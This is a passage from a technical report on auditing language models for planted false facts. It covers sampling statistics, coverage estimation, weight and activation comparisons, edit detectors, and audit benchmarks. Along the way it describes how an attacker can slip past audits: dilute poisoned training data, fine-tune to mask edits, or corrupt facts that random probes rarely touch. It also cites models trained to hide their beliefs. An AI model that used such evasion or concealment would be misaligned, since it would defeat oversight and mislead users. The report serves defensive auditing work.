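with probability at least 1 − γ. For 5,000 draws and 95% confidence, this comes to about 7 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 17% and 31%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 draws.

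*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to model outputs, notes that failing to merge paraphrases inflates the count of items seen once. The estimate then overstates how many items have yet to appear.

The 24% is a share of the model's future answers, not of its facts. It could come from 2,400 facts that each appear once in 10,000 answers, or from 24 million that each appear once in 100 million.

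Software testers use the same idea in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. *STADS* treats kinds of program behavior like species that a biologist is still discovering. If no error has appeared after n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that one remains undiscovered in the fuzzer's search space. The bound does not cover errors outside that space. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that have come up in testing fewer than some minimum number of times. An auditor could use it to estimate how often users will ask about topics that have had fewer than, say, five probes.

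For deliberate corruption, the main limitation is that the estimate describes only what the sampling process would produce, and an attacker may plant a false fact that sampling rarely produces. Even if facts the auditor had not seen made up only 1% of answers, there could still be a million of them, each appearing once in 100 million answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad response, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast problems across up to about 1,000 times as many queries. This should work best when some test prompts already come close to causing the problem. If a false fact affects only a single question, prompts about anything else have almost no chance of producing it, so they give no warning of it.

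### How many theorems models know

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know. They prompted each of nine models 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page.

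To forecast how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further answers, the classical formula is

new theorems ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …,

where n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. This works well up to t = 1, which means doubling the sample. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so fast that small random variations in the counts overwhelm the result. The smoothed version multiplies the term for theorems seen s times by the probability that a binomial variable, with k trials and success probability 1/(t + 1), is at least s. This shrinks the later terms and removes all those beyond the k-th. The researchers chose a k of 6, 8 or 10 for each model and set t to 100.

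| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a higher estimated total. This is because the number of theorems seen once, twice, three times and so on fell more steeply for GPT-4o, and under the formula, a steep fall implies that many rare theorems have yet to appear. For human diseases, the nine models named between 23% and 100% of their estimated totals.

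The estimates are reliable when they extrapolate to only a few times as much data. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest. The totals in the table assume 100 times as much data. Eriksson (2026) explains in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that extrapolating by a factor much larger than about the logarithm of the sample size requires extra assumptions about how rare the unseen items are. For 600,000 answers, that logarithm is about 13.

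Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around t = 80. But the smoothed formula levels off for any data if k stays fixed. With k = 6, it approaches

6n₁ − 15n₂ + 20n₃ − 15n₄ + 6n₅ − n₆

as t grows. The plateau therefore doesn't show that a model has run out of theorems.

The totals are also a poor measure of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201 theorems, but it kept repeating the famous ones when asked for a list. Clearer instructions and more varied sampling both raised the estimates. Eriksson's distinction between how much one could discover and how much one will discover matters here, because an auditor needs to know which facts the model would state if someone asked. An auditor who borrowed the method would also have to change the step that discards answers no source confirms, because it would discard a planted falsehood.

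### Facts that are rare in tests and common in use

A fact can come up often in use even if it almost never comes up in testing. Suppose questions about one drug make up 1 in 100,000 of an auditor's probes but a tenth of the questions at a particular hospital, and the model gets all of them wrong. After 10,000 random probes, there is a 90% chance that none were about the drug. The auditor then can't tell whether the hospital will get wrong answers to 10% of its questions or to none.

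Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on this uncertainty. Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behavior and δ the share in use. Let L be the difference in average harm between affected and unaffected inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. However the auditor uses the answers to m random probes, the average error in the estimated harm is at least

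(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

in the worse of two cases, a sound model and a corrupted one. For the hospital, with L = 1, this is about 2.3 percentage points. Detecting the false dose with 95% probability takes about 3/ε, or 300,000, random probes.

Choosing each probe based on earlier answers may not help. If each input is affected at random with probability ε, Srivastava proves that m adaptive queries reach an affected input with probability at most mε. The error in the estimated harm is then at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε). This lower bound is much smaller than the one for random probes, because randomly scattered affected inputs are on average as rare in use as in tests.

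These worst-case results don't show that typical models behave this way. They assume that a corrupted model gives exactly the same answers as a sound one on all unaffected inputs and unmistakably different answers on affected ones. They also assume that the auditor sees only answers and has no data on how people will use the model. If a false fact also spoils related answers, an auditor has more chances to notice it. If the hospital shares 29 of its questions, chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is about the drug.

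Real edits can come close to the worst case, since an edit can be so selective that random prompts almost never touch it.

### When the target is on the list

Corruption can be easy to expose once the auditor has the right candidate. In the ToxScreen experiments, Hughes and colleagues ranked candidate strings, including the planted trigger, by how often each one produced the bad behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger instead of choosing from candidates never recovered it.

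Even with the trigger on the list, the ranking often failed. Some attacks had little effect, and some models were so easy to mislead that many harmless strings worked as well as the trigger. In one model, the trigger ranked 345th. In another, it ranked first, but 97% of random strings also caused the bad behavior, so the ranking was not evidence of tampering.

One of the attacks is closer to a corrupted fact. It has no trigger phrase, and the model writes negatively about a particular person whenever that person comes up. For the strongest version on each of six models, 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed the target were negative. A few questions about the right person would expose the attack, but an auditor who doesn't suspect that person has no reason to ask about them. Sun and colleagues' search for poisoned tasks likewise missed most poisoned models when the target task was not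 among the candidates.

### Extending and measuring coverage

Combining lists from different sources is the simplest way to raise coverage. If three lists each cover 10% of the facts and their omissions are independent, together they cover 27%. With ten corrupted facts, that raises the ceiling on the chance of detection from 65% to 96%.

No single source is close to complete. For *Beyond Questions* (2026), Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents on each of 10,000 subjects. A language model drew an average of 110 statements per subject from the articles and short extracts of the web documents, and only 17 of these came from Wikipedia. For 100 of the subjects, the researchers also compared collections of different sizes and found that 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200.

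An auditor can measure coverage with capture–recapture, a method from biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how a biologist catches and tags some animals, releases them, and later catches a second sample. If few animals in the second sample have tags, the population is large.

With two lists of n₁ and n₂ facts that have n₁₂ facts in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

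Suppose one pharmacist lists 2,000 important facts about drugs, another lists 1,500, and 600 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 5,000. The combined list has 2,900 facts, or about 58% of that total.

This works only if the lists are independent. If both pharmacists had worked from the same handbook, they might have had 1,200 facts in common. The estimated total would then be 2,500 and the apparent coverage 92%, even if the true total were 5,000 and the true coverage 46%. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) warns that the samples must come from the real world, not from the database being examined. It reports that related estimators, applied to Wikidata, converged to the true number of missing items for five of eight categories. A contributor who adds many items at once can instead make the estimated total too high.

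Checking the entries on a list can't show what the list leaves out. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any procedure that selects items from a large collection, such as a search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Checks inside the selection would give the same results even if every item outside it were relevant, so the auditor has to sample from the excluded items.

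If a random sample of n excluded items contains none that belonged on the list, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all excluded items belonged there. Suppose the auditor picked the 100,000 facts from the 38.4 million in GPTKB 2.0. A clean sample of 3,000 excluded facts would still allow for about 38,000 important omissions. Showing that there are fewer than 1,000 would take about 115,000 checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method, even an adaptive one, can do much better. If the auditor finds omissions and extends the list, they need a fresh sample to certify the new list.

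The method also requires a collection of facts to sample from, and no complete collection exists. The auditor can sample from GPTKB 2.0 instead, but the result won't cover facts missing from it.

An easier check is to ask experts who haven't seen the list to name facts that matter. Suppose a pharmacist names 50 drug facts that would be dangerous to get wrong, and 45 of them are on the list. The estimated coverage is 90%, and if the 50 are a fair sample of such facts, the auditor can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 80%. With 80% coverage and a sensitivity of 0.8, detecting ten corrupted facts takes about 40,400 probes.

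The estimate applies only to the kind of fact a pharmacist would name. An attacker with an unusual aim, such as discrediting one small company, might corrupt facts that no expert would think to list. Finding those may require a method that works without a list, such as comparing the model with a trusted copy.

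## Does a trusted copy or access to internals reduce the number of probes?

With a trusted copy, an auditor can replace tens of thousands of probes with a few dozen queries if the attacker implanted the false facts by training the model on little else. The advantage shrinks quickly if the attacker mixes ordinary text into the training data. Access to the model's internals without a trusted copy helps more with checking a suspicious fact than with finding one.

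### Comparing files

Comparing a model file's cryptographic hash with that of a trusted copy takes no probes. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. If the hashes match, the two files are identical for all practical purposes, so nobody has changed any facts in the model since the developer made the trusted copy.

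But the trusted copy may itself be corrupted. If planted web pages reached the developer's training data, the original file already contains the false facts, and every exact copy will pass a hash check.

A hash mismatch is hard to interpret because every legitimate update changes the hash, as does rounding the weights to save memory. The mismatch looks the same whether an update contains ten false facts or none. Customers who use a model over the internet have no weights file to check.

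Hashing each layer separately also shows which layers changed. ROME and MEMIT, two common methods for editing facts, change one layer or a few neighboring ones, as Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. A file that differs from the trusted copy in a single layer therefore looks like it was edited with such a method. An attacker could hide this pattern by lightly fine-tuning the whole model afterwards.

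### Comparing answers

When the files differ, the auditor can put the same questions to both models and look for disagreements. The auditor then no longer needs a trusted answer to every question, and ordinary errors that both models make don't show up as disagreements. If an innocent update changes 1% of the model's answers, the 25,886 questions in the running example produce about 259 innocent disagreements, compared with about 1,300 ordinary errors when the auditor checks a single model against a trusted source.

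A trusted copy doesn't reduce the number of questions, because its answers differ from the corrupted model's only when the auditor asks about a corrupted fact. To ask fewer questions, the auditor has to find traces of the false facts in the model's responses to unrelated text. Localize-and-Detect looked for such traces in next-token probabilities, but it needed a list of candidate tasks. Three newer methods work without one.

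### Activation differences

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, using a method that needs access to the internals of both versions. The auditor runs both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and records their activations, the numbers each version computes internally, at the middle layer. The auditor then subtracts one version's activations from the other's and averages over all the texts, which gives one difference for each of the five positions.

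The auditor can insert this average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives, and read the words that come out. The auditor can also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which pushes the answers toward the subject of the training. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake baking.

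The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had implanted false facts in 20 of these, using five sets of facts in four models each. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the activation data, sent up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and described what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, but scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for 30%. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation data identified the general subject for 39% and scored at least 4 for 1%.

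All 33 models had undergone some unusual training, so the agent had to work out what had changed rather than whether anything harmful had. These results are therefore not detection rates in the sense used for the running example.

The trace probably comes from overfitting. All the training documents concern the same subject, so the model can predict them better by favoring that subject in every context. Removing the average difference from the activations made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

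In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compared internals in a more elaborate way, training a separate network on about 200 million tokens to break the two models' activations into recognizable features. The network performed about as well as activation differences on ten models, two of which had false facts. In one of those two, it found a feature that responded to text about abortion votes in Kansas. This again identifies only the subject, so the auditor would still have to find out which claim about the votes was false.

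### Contrastive decoding

An auditor can recover the claims themselves with less access. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used only the probabilities that both models assign to every possible next token. They had the fine-tuned model continue almost empty text, such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat format. At each step, they scored every possible next token *x* as

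(1 + β) log p_tuned(*x*) − β log p_base(*x*),

and sampled from the resulting distribution. With β = 1, their default, each token's weight is its probability in the fine-tuned model squared, divided by its probability in the base model.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "city" a probability of 20% and "cake" 4%, while the base model gives them 20% and 0.1%. The weight of "city" is 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2, and that of "cake" is 0.04²/0.001 = 1.6. The weighting changes "cake" from one-fifth as likely as "city" to eight times as likely. To keep the text readable, the method excludes any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's.

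The researchers generated 50 texts of up to 300 tokens from each of 20 models, which had the same five sets of false facts as Minder and colleagues' models. One language model summarized the texts, and another graded the summary. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details from the implanted facts, such as exact names or numbers. Contrastive decoding averaged at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models, while activation differences averaged 2.42 across all 20. On the smaller models, contrastive decoding took about 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for activation differences.

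Amplifying the difference matters most in large models. With β = 0, which means sampling from the fine-tuned model alone, the average grade was 3.71 for a 1-billion-parameter model but 1.82 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

The texts also contained traces of how the training documents were made. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her, including her in 25–56% of the documents in four of the five sets. Such a character would help an auditor who has found a false answer determine whether somebody implanted it.

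If each of the 50 texts contained 20 claims, the auditor would have 1,000 claims to check against a trusted source, about 4% of the 25,886 in the running example. But many commercial services return only a few top probabilities or none, and Brzozowski and colleagues note that the method doesn't work with those services. The auditor also needs more than a few top probabilities from the trusted model.

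### Mining the differences for words

The third method compares the two models without generating text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts and compared their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most in the fine-tuned model, then counted how often each token appeared across the lists. For a model with false facts about cake baking, the most frequent tokens included "Technique," "Professional" and "Frozen."

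The result is a list of words, which can indicate a subject but not a specific claim. The method's advantage is that it detects small changes in the scores of unlikely words, which might never appear in generated text.

The most relevant test for scattered false facts used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The word list contained terms related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin," a programming language. The terms also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds," which matched one about probabilities.

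This could shorten the search in the running example. Suppose the words point to subjects that cover 1,000 of the 100,000 facts, and three of the ten corrupted facts are among them. With perfect probes, the auditor then needs only 631 random probes of those 1,000 facts for a 95% chance of detection. Checking all 1,000 would be simpler. As with the 1,000 drug doses, it would barely weaken the search of the other facts, even if the word list were misleading.

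However, all 52 beliefs were about reward models, and "AI" was the most frequent token on the list. Ten false facts about unrelated subjects might leave a weaker trace.

### When ordinary text dilutes the trace

An attacker can weaken these traces by mixing ordinary text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web documents. Even 4,000 web documents reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 web documents, no agent achieved an average grade above 2, so at best the agents identified the subject.

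In one small Llama model, the added text also made the false facts take hold less well, but this effect was much weaker in the other two models. An attacker may therefore be able to hide the trace and still implant the false facts nearly as well. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted mostly survived challenges even though the synthetic documents were mixed equally with web documents.

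Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models trained on synthetic text containing false facts about cake baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant words than activation differences did, and an agent given its word list earned higher grades. The comparison covered only one family of models, with 1.7 billion parameters.

A real update could dilute the false facts far more. Suppose an attacker adds 2,000 documents about each of ten false facts to an update of two million documents. Ordinary documents then outnumber the attacker's by 99 to 1. Peng and colleagues found that altered facts still did damage at that level of dilution, but the Diff Mining tests stopped at 2 to 1. The trace fades so much between 0 to 1 and 1 to 1 that it would probably be unreadable at 99 to 1, but these experiments don't settle the question.

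Minder and colleagues tested something closer to a varied update. They compared models trained on false facts with the base models from before chat training, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. But the training on false facts came last and in one block, which may be why it stood out. If an attacker scattered the same documents through the whole update, the result could be very different.

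### Recognizing an edited fact

Some methods look for signs of editing in a single model. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts to tell the two apart. For each fact, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded the activations at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

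The classifier was tested on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with four editing methods and two collections of facts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edited facts caught with the share of flagged facts that had been edited, ranged from 53.6 to 98.0. Guessing scores about 50. The classifier did best on ROME and MEMIT edits and worst on methods that use a second network to compute the weight changes.

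Editing often makes the model assign an unusually high probability to the new answer, which gives the classifier a signal to use. Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5% for original facts and 87% for facts edited with ROME. In the newer Llama 3.2, the probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily, so the signal may be weaker.

The classifier doesn't reduce the number of facts to test, because the auditor has to supply each one, but it can greatly reduce the work of checking them. In the best case, GPT-J with ROME edits, it caught 97.4% of edited facts and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited ones. In the running example, the auditor would run it on about 26,600 random facts and look up the true answer only for the 370 or so that it flagged. At a 5% ordinary error rate, about 18 of the model's flagged answers would be ordinary errors,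 assuming the classifier flags those at the same rate as other unedited facts. That is fewer than the 26 that remain after a screen with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In the worst case, the classifier would flag about 43% of unedited facts and miss nearly half of the edited ones.

Using the classifier also requires knowing what kind of edit to expect. Youssef and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the editing method, and they didn't test facts implanted by fine-tuning. They left detecting whether a model has been edited at all to future work.

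Holmov and colleagues found another sign of editing when they looked for weights that all ROME and MEMIT edits depend on, regardless of which fact was changed. They trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. The mask removed 4.5–15.3% of the weights, depending on the model and method, and made the model prefer the original answer again in 68–82% of cases when tested on edits not used in training. This suggests that such edits suppress the original fact without erasing it.

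An auditor could ask each question with and without the mask and look for answers that change. This needs no trusted copy, but the auditor has to know which layer to mask and still has to ask about the right fact. The mask also slightly changes how the model predicts ordinary text, so some answers about unedited facts would probably change too.

### Auditing without a list or a copy

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. These are habits rather than false facts, so the results apply only indirectly to knowledge corruption. The benchmark is useful here mainly because the auditor has neither a list of candidates nor a trusted copy.

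The researchers trained half of the models on chats in which an assistant showed the behavior, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit the behavior, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
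|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to internals. Tools that do use internals helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

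Models trained on documents were easier to audit, probably because the documents explicitly described the models' behavior. These models disclosed that behavior more readily, and when made to continue raw text, they produced text similar to the documents. Raw-text continuation succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of investigations of these models. Synthetic documents about a false fact also state the claim explicitly, so the same approach might reveal it. But if the update includes millions of other documents, the model may produce text similar to those instead.

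The agent often failed to benefit from useful evidence. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. In other cases it had a good clue but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one tool's summaries clearly showed that the model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for excessive agreement with the user. An auditor checking facts has an advantage, because it can use a trusted source to settle whether a suspicious claim is true.

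### Checking for a substituted model

Customers often reach a model through a reseller, who could save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. Auditors can detect this with very few queries and no access to internals.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the model for random digits or short random strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own biases. A classifier scores how unlike the genuine model each reply looks, and the auditor averages the scores. The chance of confusing the two models falls exponentially with the number of queries *m*, roughly as e^(a − Im). The auditor estimates *a* and *I* from a small pilot on known models, then solves for the number of queries that brings the error down to a chosen level δ:

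m = (a + ln(1/δ))/I.

If *a* is 0 and *I* is 0.6, for example, five queries reduce the error to 5%. Setting the number before contacting the reseller prevents the auditor from stopping whenever the results look convenient. In tests on 17 commercial and open models, eight queries were enough to rank a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model 99% of the time.

A more careful reseller might reroute only some requests. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and a share *q* of its replies are ones the genuine model would almost never give, the auditor needs

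m = ln(1/δ)/(εq)

queries. This is the same calculation as for random probes, with εq in place of the prevalence times the sensitivity. The table sets *q* to 1 and δ to 5%. The measured figures are the typical number of queries needed to rank a partly rerouted service as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time.

| Share of replies affected | Queries by the formula | Queries measured |
|---|---|---|
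| 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 15 | 16 |
| 10% | 30 | 32 |
| 5% | 60 | 64 |
| 0.01%, as with 10 corrupted facts in 100,000 | About 30,000 | Not tested |

When no single reply is distinctive enough to reveal the substitute, the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Counting ordinary errors fails because they aren't distinctive enough either.

Substitution audits can also use factual questions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure numerical facts on which the genuine model gives a consistent answer, even if it is wrong. In a test of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44–79% of the time. The audit counts mismatches and reports a substitution if there are more than the genuine model's own inconsistency would explain. Among 16 commercial models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made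 financial sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

Replacing the whole model is easy to detect because it changes the answers to a large share of questions. If the genuine model fails to match its recorded answers on 10% of questions and a substitute fails on 40%, about 20 questions can separate them with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Ten corrupted facts among 100,000 would raise the mismatch rate from 10% to 10.009%. Detecting that by counting mismatches would take about 120 million questions.

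A reseller could therefore serve the genuine model with ten edited facts and almost certainly pass a substitution audit. There is a 0.2% chance that twenty random questions include one about those facts, and the edits need not affect how the model produces random digits. A pass lets the customer rule out a cheap replacement, but the customer can't assume that an earlier audit of the developer's copy also covers the facts in the reseller's version.

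## What can an auditor claim after finding nothing?

If 3,000 random probes of the 100,000-fact list reveal no corruption, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most 98 listed facts are corrupted, assuming perfect probes. The auditor can't claim that the model is clean, because a model with ten corrupted facts would pass the same audit 74% of the time.

### The bound after a clean sample

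Before an audit, the auditor picks a number of corrupted facts and works out how many probes would detect them. Afterwards, the auditor runs the calculation backwards. If a share p of the list is corrupted, all n probes come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this probability is still at least β is

p = 1 − β^(1/n).

For 3,000 clean probes and β = 0.05, this gives 0.0998%.

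Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with it and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. They warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

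At 95% confidence, the formula is close to 3/n, which is the planning approximation n ≈ 3/p rearranged. The rule of three, as this is called, has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same review notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. Likewise, the figure of 98 corrupted facts is an upper limit, not an estimate of the actual number.

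An auditor who never probes the same fact twice can get a slightly tighter limit from the hypergeometric formula. A model with 98 corrupted facts passes all 3,000 probes 5.05% of the time, and one with 99 passes 4.9% of the time, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most 98 facts are corrupted.

| Clean probes | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit, perfect probes | Exact limit, sensitivity 0.8 |
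|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 297 | 372 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 98 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 28 | 35 |
| 25,886 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

The limit depends on how many different facts the auditor tests. If the auditor uses 3,000 questions to test 600 facts in five wordings each, the limit is 496 corrupted facts, even if the repeated wordings catch every corrupted fact among the 600.

The formula also assumes that every probe has the same chance of revealing corruption. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply it to software that estimates shoppers' ages. They calculate that about 1,500 successes in a row show a failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. They treat this as a rule of thumb, because the software is more likely to fail on some ages than on others. An auditor who draws facts at random meets the assumption, since every draw is equally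 likely to land on a corrupted fact.

Another of their cautions does apply. They set the software's age threshold after the test, at a level where the software just passes, and acknowledge that this can make it look too reliable. An auditor makes the same mistake by relaxing the grading rules until every suspicious answer passes.

### When the audit finds some corrupted facts

One confirmed hit proves that the model is corrupted, but the developer will also want to know how much more corruption there could be. The usual way to estimate this range is the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. After k hits in n probes, its upper limit is the prevalence at which k or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the prevalence at which k or more would occur that often.

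Three hits in 3,000 probes suggest a prevalence of 0.1%, or about 100 corrupted facts. The 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 20 to 290 facts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that such intervals are "exact" only in the sense that they use exact probabilities. They contain the true value at least 95% of the time, often more.

An auditor who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side. On the finite list, the limit is then 98 corrupted facts after no hits, 156 after one and 207 after two. Statistical software often defaults to a two-sided interval, whose upper limit after no hits is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

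### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if auditors used the method on many models, and all its assumptions held, at least 95% of their limits would be at or above the true number of corrupted facts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of statistical results, including the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. This is wrong because the number of corrupted facts in a given model is fixed, so it is either at most 98 or it isn't.

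The 95% also refers to all the models tested, not to the subset that pass. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models that each have 99 corrupted facts. About 49 will pass, and the claim of "at most 98" will be wrong for all of them. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because it gives a wrong limit for fewer than 5% of the models tested.

Below the limit, smaller numbers of corrupted facts are more compatible with a clean result. A model with ten corrupted facts passes 3,000 probes 74% of the time, one with 50 passes 22% of the time and one with 98 about 5% of the time. Numbers above the limit are still possible. Greenland and colleagues stress that data alone can't rule out a value outside the interval, since a false assumption could have produced the result. In an audit, the doubtful assumption might be that the attacker couldn't predict which probes would be drawn.

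*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* argues that a confidence interval has no meaning beyond how often its method produces intervals that contain the true value, unless another theory of inference supplies one. This view may be too strict for practical use, but an auditor who wants to state the probability that a model is clean does need another theory.

### How much a prior decides

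An auditor can calculate that probability with Bayesian statistics, but only by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible number of corrupted facts before the audit. When corruption is rare, the prior largely determines the answer.

Suppose one auditor, before probing, considers every number of corrupted facts from 0 to 100,000 equally likely. After n clean probes of N facts, the probability that the model has no corrupted facts is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is 3% for 3,000 probes. The probability that it has at least ten is 74%, and the probability that it has at most 98, the same limit as before, is 95%.

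A second auditor starts out 99% sure that nobody has tampered with the model and gives the other 1% to an attack on exactly ten facts. The same 3,000 clean probes reduce the probability of an attack from 1% to

0.01 × 0.737 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.737) = 0.74%.

One auditor puts the probability of a clean model at 3% and the other at 99.3%, though both saw the same answers. The second auditor's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior.

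*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses broad, uniform priors to measure a model's accuracy, because a more specific prior can be arbitrary and bias the result. But a uniform prior is far from neutral for sparse corruption, since it puts the expected number of corrupted facts at about 50,000 of the 100,000.

An auditor can more usefully report how much the audit should change anyone's opinion. Three thousand clean probes multiply the odds that the model has ten corrupted facts rather than none by 0.74, and 25,886 clean probes multiply them by 0.05. Readers can multiply their own prior odds by the same factor.

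### Normal approximations

The most common error bar for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If the observed share of hits is q, the 95% interval is

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

With no hits, q is zero and the interval has zero width, which implies that the model is certain to be clean. With one hit in 3,000 probes, the interval runs from −0.03% to 0.10%. Its lower end is impossible, and its upper end is about half the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.19%.

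Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They found the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but an audit for rare corruption can ask that many and still get too few hits for the approximation to be reliable. For example, their formula gives a negative lower end for the interval whenever 3,000 probes produce one to three hits.

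They prefer another approximation, the Wilson interval, because they consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. For a clean audit, however, the exact Clopper–Pearson limit is safer. After 3,000 clean probes, the one-sided Wilson limit is about 90 corrupted facts, but a model with 91 would pass the audit 6.3% of the time, more often than the 5% allowed.

### Claims about many subjects

Suppose the list covers 20 subjects with 5,000 facts each, and the auditor finds no corruption in 150 random probes of each subject. For any one subject, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most 97 facts are corrupted. If the auditor makes this claim for all 20, the chance that at least one of the claims is wrong can reach 64%.

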